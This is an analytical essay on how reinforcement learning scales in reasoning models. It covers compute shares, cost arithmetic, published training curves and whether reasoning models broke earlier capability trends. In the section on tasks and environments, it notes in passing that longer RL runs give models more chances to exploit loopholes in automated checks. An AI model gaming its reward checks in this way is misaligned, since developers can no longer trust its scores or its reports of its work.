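Self-play pretraining has so far used very little compute. RL on pretrained language models was in a similar position in January 2025, when several companies had shown that it worked but none had spent much on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that AI had reached a "crossover point", where a powerful new method was so early on its scaling curve that it could make big gains quickly. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", he wrote of RL, and companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

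That is the overhang argument, made by someone who could act on it. How large the gains could be and how long they would last depended on how much compute RL was already using and what it needed besides chips.

### RL's share in the first reasoning models

When Josh You of Epoch AI collected the public evidence in May 2025, OpenAI had said little about its compute spending. But a chart at the launch of o3 showed that it had used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. Josh You thinks the chart counts only RL compute, because its first point has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training could hardly have solved an AIME problem.

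The chart gives ratios and no absolute amounts. For those, You turned to three models whose developers had published more.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of the base model's pretraining compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

The figure in the last row comes from Microsoft's 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, the model generated about 460 million tokens. Multiplying that by 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

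The NVIDIA and Microsoft models did well on benchmarks with very little RL compute, but this is weak evidence of how much the first company to develop such abilities would need. Before RL, both models learned to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, DeepSeek-R1 in NVIDIA's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, so they benefited from RL that those companies had already done.

The 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 is probably much too high. It comes from Ege Erdil, who estimated that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL. Khatri and colleagues put the share at 3.75% for R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained with RL alone, by comparing about 100,000 GPU-hours for RL with about 2.66 million for pretraining. DeepSeek's count of training steps also implies a share well below 20%. The run produced about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, the model wrote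 53 billion tokens, about a fortieth of Erdil's estimate. With 37 billion active parameters, that takes about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining compute.

The two lower of the three estimates differ mainly in what is being counted. RL's share of chip time is about ten times its share of FLOP, probably because a chip generating text one token at a time does far less arithmetic per hour than one pretraining a model. Chip time is the better measure here, since a developer who wants more RL has to take chips away from other work.

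The size of the overhang depends heavily on the estimate used. A developer whose RL compute is 20% of its pretraining compute needs five times as much RL compute to match pretraining. At 3.75% it needs 27 times as much, and at 0.4% it needs 250 times as much. In the toy model, if a tenfold increase in compute is worth as much in RL as in pretraining, these increases put the developer 1.2, 2.4 and 4.0 years ahead of the old trend.

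Amodei's dollar figures fit the lower estimates. At You's figure of $2 per GPU-hour, the RL run for R1-Zero cost about $200,000, and pretraining its base model cost more than $5 million.

### What each tenfold increase costs

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, worked out why the early increases were almost free. Ord is a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and he was writing in November 2025. If RL uses a fraction r of the pretraining compute, the two stages together use 1 + r times as much as pretraining alone. Ten times more RL then multiplies the total by

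(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Total compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

A developer that uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining can increase RL compute a hundredfold while slightly less than doubling its training bill. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the bill by about 50. Scaling RL is therefore cheap only until it uses about as much compute as pretraining.

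Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have been the first in the table, from 1% to 10%. If so, o3's extra RL used about 9% more training compute. He estimates that OpenAI could have got the same improvement by letting the model write three times as many tokens in each answer, but that would have tripled the cost of running the model for every customer. Leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them.

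xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had apparently reached parity by July 2025. Its launch video for Grok 4 included a bar chart in which RL compute was as large as pretraining compute. The company trained the model on 200,000 GPUs in its Colossus data centre, where it had also trained Grok 3, so this is a clear case of a developer turning an existing cluster over to RL. But a bar chart in a launch video is rough evidence. If xAI was counting GPU-hours, and its RL ran as DeepSeek's did, the share in FLOP could have been closer to a tenth.

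Ord thought that by November 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. He estimated that developers had by then scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. He thought scaling RL a further 10 or 100 times might still bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, but after that he expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

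Josh You had predicted roughly this timing. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would increase a hundredfold in six to ten months, which is close to the eight months in the toy model. He expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

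### What moved easily

RL alternates between two jobs throughout a run. Some chips generate answers with the current model, and others update the model on the graded answers. A company that sells access to its models already has fast software for generating answers, because that is what its customers pay for. When NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra, it generated the answers in 8-bit arithmetic, which its H100 chips do about twice as fast as 16-bit, and kept 16-bit for the updates. The whole RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, or about six days on a thousand chips.

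The software for joining the two jobs was less mature, and it caused the rounding errors in Khatri and colleagues' early runs. Changing one layer of the model fixed them, so a good team could expect to lose weeks rather than years to such problems.

Extra chips shorten an RL run only up to a point. DeepSeek's RL-only run used 512 chips for a little over eight days, while its pretraining run used 2,048 of the same chips for nearly two months. The RL run consisted of 10,400 steps that had to run one after another, each taking a little over a minute. With ten times as many chips, the model could have written ten times as many answers per step, but the run would still have taken more than a tenth of the time. Writing more answers per step does help, but it raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' runs by only a few points.

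Companies also reused pretrained models, which occasionally solve hard problems and so give RL the successes it needs. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months the company's gains came from RL and other post-training (all training after pretraining).

Anthropic has since published figures that show how much OpenAI improved on one pretrained model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. For OpenAI in those months, more RL on an old model raised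 the score more than better pretraining did.

The coding company Cursor did the same thing on a smaller scale. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), an agency's guide to the model, Cursor made Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times as much RL to the pretrained model behind Composer 1. Post-training ended up using more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. By Ord's arithmetic, raising RL from 5% to 100% of pretraining compute takes 1.9 times as much compute in total.

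A better starting model still helps. For Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on data with a lot of code before starting RL. Sasha Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the RL results. Shen and colleagues found the same in their small chess models.

### Tasks, environments and research compute

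A company can quickly move chips from pretraining to RL, but it also needs problems for the model to practise on. Josh You of Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the supply of suitable problems was limited, and that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough different ones to keep scaling. Developers started with mathematics contests and coding exercises because people had already collected them with answers or tests attached. Work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program or filling in a tax return, requires an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools, a task and an automatic check on the result.

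Money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. Major laboratories have considered spending $1 billion a year on such tasks, according to Liu and colleagues, but they spend far more on chips. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, $1 billion is about 2.5% of a year's spending.

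Good RL tasks and reliable checks are harder to buy than compute. Reward hacking becomes more likely as a developer uses more compute, because a longer run gives the model more chances to find a loophole in the check. A developer who multiplies RL compute by ten also needs new, harder tasks, because the old ones become too easy as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the new model's improvement to more complex RL environments as well as more training and new learning methods. Models can write some environments themselves, but in the experiments on self-made tasks, they tended to repeat themselves without new documents or examples.

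The shortage of environments is uneven across fields. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that environments would cap progress but thought a slowdown quite possible. They expected a gold rush in fields that pay well and give quick feedback, such as software engineering, and more specialised models as a result. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments in which RL on mathematics did little for coding or science. It also fits Cursor's models, which specialise in coding and have published RL budgets that are very large compared with pretraining.

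RL also needs a lot of compute for research. Before a large run, a developer has to run many smaller experiments in parallel to learn which problems, rewards and settings work. Josh You pointed out that these experiments could use far more compute than the final run, and that if this overhead persisted, reasoning models might not scale as far as people expected. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that final training runs make up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

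This has two consequences for the overhang. A developer's stock of chips is much larger than its biggest training run, so it could in principle make an RL run far larger than any pretraining run it has done. But those chips are busy, and taking them away slows research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this trade-off by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

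rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a company that moved half of its research compute into one giant RL run would slow its software progress by about 27% while the run lasted. The exponents are guesses, but a slowdown roughly like this would explain why companies don't put all their chips into the final run.

### How much is left at the end of 2026

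Cursor's later models used far more compute for post-training than for pretraining. The teaching company DataCamp estimated in May 2026 that about 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 came from Cursor's own post-training, according to Digital Applied. That is nearly six times as much as everything before it. Unusually, Cursor had little pretraining of its own to pay for, because Moonshot AI had already paid to pretrain the model. Cursor therefore never had a period when it could scale up RL with little effect on its total training cost, and ten times more RL cost it close to ten times as much. Its choice to spend so heavily is evidence that RL on coding was still worth the full cost.

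The largest companies publish much less about how they divide their compute. The most informative recent statement is Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. He adds that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

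The limit includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. So RL on most of these models also used less than 10^26 FLOP. By You's conversion from DeepSeek's costs, that much compute was worth about $200 million at 2025 prices. By 2026, then, spending on RL had barely reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions", at least for a typical Claude model, and had not reached his "billions".

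Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to the post that the statement, because it includes the word "most," is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. He had earlier guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. His revision is a reason to be cautious about all outside estimates of RL's share, including those for OpenAI.

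You's forecast did well on timing. xAI's chart showed parity between RL and pretraining compute two months after he wrote, and Cursor had gone past parity by February 2026. He expected growth in RL compute to slow to about the rate at which total compute spending is now growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The forecast did less well on the size of final training runs. He believed that the largest runs had already passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Anthropic then advanced the frontier with smaller ones. He also said that better algorithms and data might keep reasoning models improving quickly after compute growth slowed, and Kaplan's account of 2026 supports that.

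The companies for which there is any evidence have mostly used up the cheap part of the overhang, but a rough calculation suggests that an expensive part remains. Suppose a developer spends close to $40 billion a year, as Anthropic does, and trains a model for $200 million, with the compute split evenly between pretraining and RL. Ten times more RL would raise the model's cost to $1.1 billion, which is less than 3% of the year's spending. A hundred times more would raise it to $10.1 billion, or about a quarter. The developer could therefore afford the first tenfold increase fairly easily, but the second only by taking a lot of compute from customers and experiments.

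If companies could make that tenfold increase but have not done so in most of their models, chips are probably no longer the main limit on RL. Likely explanations are that good tasks are scarce or that companies now learn more from another experiment than from a bigger run. If tasks are the limit, a company that suddenly found a way to produce enough of them could scale up RL within months.

Pretraining progress has also sped up, which could renew the overhang. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If RL produces larger gains with a better pretrained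 model, as the chess experiments suggest, each new one gives developers another chance to get large gains from RL. They would already have the RL software and tasks, so the gains could arrive sooner after pretraining ends than they did with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, four months before o1.

People in the field disagree about whether RL needs better pretrained models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that one pretrained model can yield 18 months of gains, but it doesn't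 show that the gains would have continued for another 18.

The disagreement matters in practice because Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier post-training. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of RL. Under such a rule, companies would have large clusters, good pretrained models and a reason to use both for RL at once. Faisal reports that Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, and such a delay does not in itself stop a company from using the waiting chips for RL.

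## What the published training curves of reasoning models show

OpenAI has published two charts of how its reasoning models improved with more RL compute. They are the best public evidence on whether leading models keep improving as RL compute grows, because the controlled experiments used much smaller models. But each chart has few points, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the first.

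### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI published the first chart in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. The chart's two panels plot o1's accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left panel uses the compute OpenAI spent on RL, and the right uses the compute the model spent answering. In both, the points lie close to a straight line. A later version of the chart includes relative numbers, which show that each panel covers a hundredfold increase in compute.

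OpenAI showed the second chart, which uses another version of AIME, in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. The points for o1 cover three orders of magnitude of training compute, and those for o3 add a fourth. The presenters did not explain the compute axis, but it most likely counts only RL compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also rose roughly log-linearly during training. OpenAI (2025) said RL follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

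The table uses Ord's readings of the charts.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, RL training | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| o1, answering | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

### From the charts to a GPT generation

Ord uses these slopes to estimate how much RL compute would give the same gain as one generation of GPT models. He starts with the o1 chart, where the RL line is about half as steep as the inference line. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference. At the RL slopes in the table, the same gain takes 4,300 to 7,400 times as much RL compute, which Ord rounds up to 10,000.

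Percentage points are an awkward unit for this comparison because a point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than in the middle. The odds (successes divided by failures) avoid most of that problem. A rise from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about 4, and a rise from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16, or 4 squared. If Ord read the charts correctly, inference is therefore about twice as effective, whether gains are measured in percentage points or in the logarithm of the odds.

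He then checks the result against released models. If ten times as much RL has about the same effect as three times as much inference, o3 should match o1 with a third of the tokens, and it roughly does on OpenAI's cost charts. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a software-engineering test and a science test, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, which OpenAI has not said.

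Better pretraining probably does not explain these gains, since SemiAnalysis reports that all three models start from the same pretrained model. But better tasks and algorithms could explain some of the gains, in which case RL compute alone improves models less than Ord estimates.

The last step, from inference to pretraining, is the weakest. Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites Andy Jones's board-game study and a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the claim that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute. In the toy model of the overhang, this makes the relative slope s one third.

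Jones's own result implies a much smaller increase in RL for one GPT generation, about 50,000-fold. His Hex agents could replace ten times more training with about 15 times more search, so 100 times more training was equivalent to about 225 times more search. Squaring 225, as Ord's method does to convert search into RL, gives about 50,000.

A deeper problem is that Jones's agents learned Hex entirely by self-play, so the "training" in his study was RL, not pretraining. Ten times more of this training was worth fifteen times more search, whereas ten times more RL for o1 was worth three times more inference. A result about RL in a board game probably doesn't tell us what pretraining is worth in a language model.

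The exchange rate may not even be fixed. Shen and colleagues found in chess that the gain from each tenfold increase in RL grew with the amount of pretraining. According to a formula they fitted to their runs, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In the toy model, these shares correspond to values of s from 0.25 to 0.39.

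Faisal reports scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that allow another rough check. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 points above o1 after ten times as much RL, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, s was about 0.65. This probably overstates the gain from RL, because o3 also benefited from longer answers and perhaps from better tasks.

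| Basis of the estimate | Relative slope s | Lead from 100 times more RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord's conversion | 0.33 | 1.1 years |
| Ord's slopes with Jones's exchange rate | 0.43 | 1.4 years |
| Small chess models | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.8 to 1.3 years |
| OpenAI's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.65 | 2.2 years |

None of these estimates deserves much trust alone, but all of them suggest that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves capability less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ord's low estimate still allows for a large jump. By his conversion, the millionfold increase in RL compute that he thinks developers had made by November 2025 gave them one GPT generation of progress. In the toy model, that is 3.3 years of progress at the old rate.

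### Why RL might have a shallower slope

Ord links the shallow slope to how little information RL gives a model, and he quantifies the difference from pretraining in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each pretraining token carries at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Much of the text is predictable once a model has read a lot, so he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

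In RL, a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the result carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it carries 0.08. One bit for a 10,000-token answer is about 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining. For a software task that takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

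Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some of the information may be more valuable than the rest. For example, whether a program works matters more to a programmer than the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth but improves fewer skills that it doesn't directly train. The experiments in which training on mathematics did little to improve coding are consistent with that guess.

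The information argument can't explain the slope, though. In the forum discussion of Ord's paper *How well does RL scale*, a commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same score, the two lines would be equally steep. The RL line can be shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation did not have quite the right shape.

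Longer answers are a better explanation. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Suppose answer length grows in proportion to the number of answers the model has written. Total tokens then grow with the square of the number of answers, so 100 times as much compute produces only 10 times as many answers. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in answers, longer answers alone would halve its rise with each tenfold increase in compute.

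More generally, if the compute per answer grows as the number of answers to the power k, the slope is divided by k + 1. Compute can grow faster than answer length, because standard language models compare every token with all the earlier ones. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that one RL step took about four hours on 256 chips when answers averaged 100,000 tokens. Where those comparisons take up most of the compute, k is 2 and the slope falls to a third, which happens to be Ord's figure.

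This explanation assumes that the number of attempts is what matters, which nobody has tested on a leading model. If it is right, limiting the length of answers might help. The commenter expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, not three times, partly because developers would buy better training problems as compute became expensive. That would put s between 0.5 and 0.67.

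### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

A reasoning model can outperform its predecessor because it uses each token better or because it uses more tokens. In an earlier analysis, Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of its answer length and measured how far the older model scored below that line at its own answer length. He counted this gap as the direct gain from RL, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from thinking up to 30 times longer.

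| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, whose data Ord used, had suggested an even split. They attributed the newer model's gain with extended thinking switched off to RL, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for the difference in length, so his split is probably closer to the truth for this pair of models, though they are only two models from one company.

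The split can also mislead, because RL made the longer answers useful. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4%. The corresponding scores for o1 were 74.4% and 83.3%. Voting differs from thinking longer, but these results show that a developer could not have matched o1 just by running GPT-4o many more times.

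A commenter in the forum discussion made a similar objection, that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. Ord accepted this but replied that his point is about who pays and when. A developer pays for RL once, but somebody has to pay for the longer answers every time they use the model.

A company can release a much better model soon after an RL run ends, but people will get the full gain only on tasks that justify its higher price. As a result, benchmark scores may jump while the ability people use every day improves more slowly.

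### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL gains come largely with longer answers and that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve. It objects to the slope mainly because a few points on unlabelled axes are weak support for Ord's 10,000-fold figure.

It also expects OpenAI's RL to have become more efficient since o3. When RL was a tiny part of training costs, OpenAI had little reason to economise on it. The ScaleRL recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older method on similar tests, though at far smaller scales. An improvement that large would cancel Ord's factor of two between RL and inference.

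The objection is reasonable, but Ord's comparisons between models already include some of this progress. Whatever OpenAI improved between o1 and o3 helped produce the threefold reduction in tokens. The best reason to doubt his slope is that he can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that changed.

The price of a given ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year.

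At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Costs may start to fall more slowly, because very small models lack some abilities and cheap models that imitate stronger ones tend to be brittle. But if the decline continues, most people will encounter a new ability a year or two after it first appears, once it is cheap enough to use.

### Curves published in 2026

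OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have published comparable RL curves in 2026, but three other companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on pretraining.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear gains against the number of RL steps, both in the model's success on a single attempt and in its chance of succeeding at least once in 16. These scores are for the training problems, but accuracy on unseen problems also rose smoothly. Steps are a poor substitute for compute, because the compute per step changes with the length of the answers. Meta penalised long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. A smooth rise in score can therefore accompany an abrupt change in how the model works, such as this one,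 which Meta calls a "phase transition".

At the Chinese company ByteDance, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters on about 10,000 programming-contest problems and tested it on 456 others. Across successive stages of the training run, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length.

The curve of accuracy against answer length changed when the training method changed. In one run, the model first learned to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. It then reached about 38% accuracy at around 70,000 tokens per answer, where the ordinary run had levelled off at about 33%. In another run, the curve became steeper when a reward that shrank gradually from 60,000 tokens onwards replaced a hard limit of 90,000 tokens.

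After Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on answer length to 120,000 tokens, the model that had learned to judge solutions kept improving on the same trend. So when a training curve flattens, the cause may be a setting that the developer can change. To avoid still longer answers, Zhang and colleagues had the finished system work on 16 solutions in parallel, checking and revising each up to 16 times. This took 7.6 million tokens per problem. The system's single final answer was right about as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 separate attempts right.

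In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the average score on coding tasks and the best score among several attempts both rose steadily throughout RL. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve stayed flat or shrank. Cursor used a much larger model, pretrained it further on code, and never trained on the same task twice, so several differences could explain the better result. Of the three sets of curves, Cursor's give the most support to the view that RL adds abilities, but they cover only software.

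All these companies published curves from successful models, and a stalled run would be unlikely to appear in a launch post. So the published curves probably make RL look smoother and more dependable than it is.

### What a straight line says about jumps

Neither OpenAI chart has a point far above the line, so the charts show no sign that o1 or o3 suddenly gained mathematical ability at some critical amount of RL compute.

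The line does not show where the gains end, because a straight line and an S-curve can look alike, as they did for Cheng and colleagues. The two shapes stay close even on the o3 chart, where scores run from 26% to 88%. Halfway along the compute axis, a straight line between the two ends gives 57% and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives about 62%, a difference of less than one question on a 15-question AIME paper.

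The start of the curve is also missing, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. If the o3 chart's line continued to the left, it would fall to GPT-4o's 9.3% at about a twelfth of the first point's compute, and to 0% at about a fiftieth. These estimates are rough, because GPT-4o's score and the chart's scores come from different versions of AIME. The real curve must flatten out before it reaches 0%. Any leap that OpenAI's models made with almost no RL compute would be off the left edge of the chart.

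Most importantly, the axis measures compute and not time. At 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, the same line can describe very different speeds:

| Growth in RL compute | Gain on AIME in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Tenfold every four months, as from o1 to o3 | 46 points |
| Fourfold a year, like total training compute | 9 points |

The rate in the first row is five times the rate in the second, and at that pace the score would go from 26% to 88% in 16 months. Anyone who extended the o1 line by a factor of ten in September 2024 would have expected a gain of about 16 points, close to the average on the later chart. They would also have needed to know that OpenAI would make that tenfold increase within months.

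## Whether reasoning models broke the trend of AI progress

OpenAI's charts show that o1 and o3 improved steadily with RL compute, but they don't show whether switching to RL put the models ahead of where AI would otherwise have been. To find out, researchers have compared them with earlier trends in three measures: the scores of models pretrained with more and more compute, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

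### How much pretraining o1 was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models whose pretraining compute is roughly known, such as the GPT series, and fit an S-curve that relates compute to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
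3. Divide that by the compute used for the model it started from.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the answer for o1 was about nine. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, this is worth

log(9) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.6 years of scaling

OpenAI probably achieved this gain with less than 20% more training compute. The gains on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, were also around tenfold. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. That range is equivalent to zero to 3.3 years of scaling.

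The same model could gain very different amounts on different tests. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, a difference equal to one year of scaling. Reasoning models had almost no advantage on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, or on a test of fiction writing. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

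Epoch AI's main explanation is that companies have worked hard on mathematics and that its answers are easy to check, which gives RL a clear signal. Image tasks may also depend on skills that RL did not train. But reasoning models did notably better on another benchmark that uses images, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute.

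These estimates also depend on how long the model thinks. In Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, versions with larger thinking budgets tended to have larger gains, so part of the gain reflects the compute used for each answer.

Another problem may make the gain look too small. The S-curve runs through models of different ages, and the newer ones had better algorithms as well as more compute. Some of the progress that the curve attributes to compute therefore came from algorithms, so the curve underestimates how much compute it would take to match o1 without better algorithms.

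### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by about 14.

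The lines are already apart on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The old trend gives 132.6 for that day and the new one 137.3. With the unrounded old rate of 6.4 points a year, the size of the discontinuity is

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years

The lead then grows, as the table shows. The old trend is extended beyond February 2025, when its last model came out.

| Date | Old trend | Reasoning trend | Lead over the old trend |
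| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 0.7 years |
| July 2025 | 137.9 | 149.0 | 1.7 years |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 2.9 years |

Reasoning models mostly brought a lasting increase in the rate of AI progress, with a small jump at the start. AlexNet was about three to six years ahead of the trend in its first year.

o1-mini's score is too close to the old trend to be sure that it broke the trend. It scored 136.6, and the old trend's 90% range for a new model on its release date was about 127 to 138. That put it 4 points above the trend's central line, not much more than GPT-4, which is about 3 points above the line fitted through it and its successors. The full version of o1, released that December, is a clearer break. It scored 142.7, which was above the old trend's range and 1.3 years ahead of its central line.

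The change of rate is better supported, but its size depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. The best score among non-reasoning models barely rose in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5. It rose 11 points in the following year, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Compared with 11 points a year, the reasoning models' 14 points a year looks like a modest speed-up.

Epoch AI's earlier work also suggests that progress sped up before o1, the first reasoning model. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, and by about 15 points a year after that. The change came five months before o1. Its date is uncertain because the method assumes a single sudden break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The scores from before 2023 are also unreliable.

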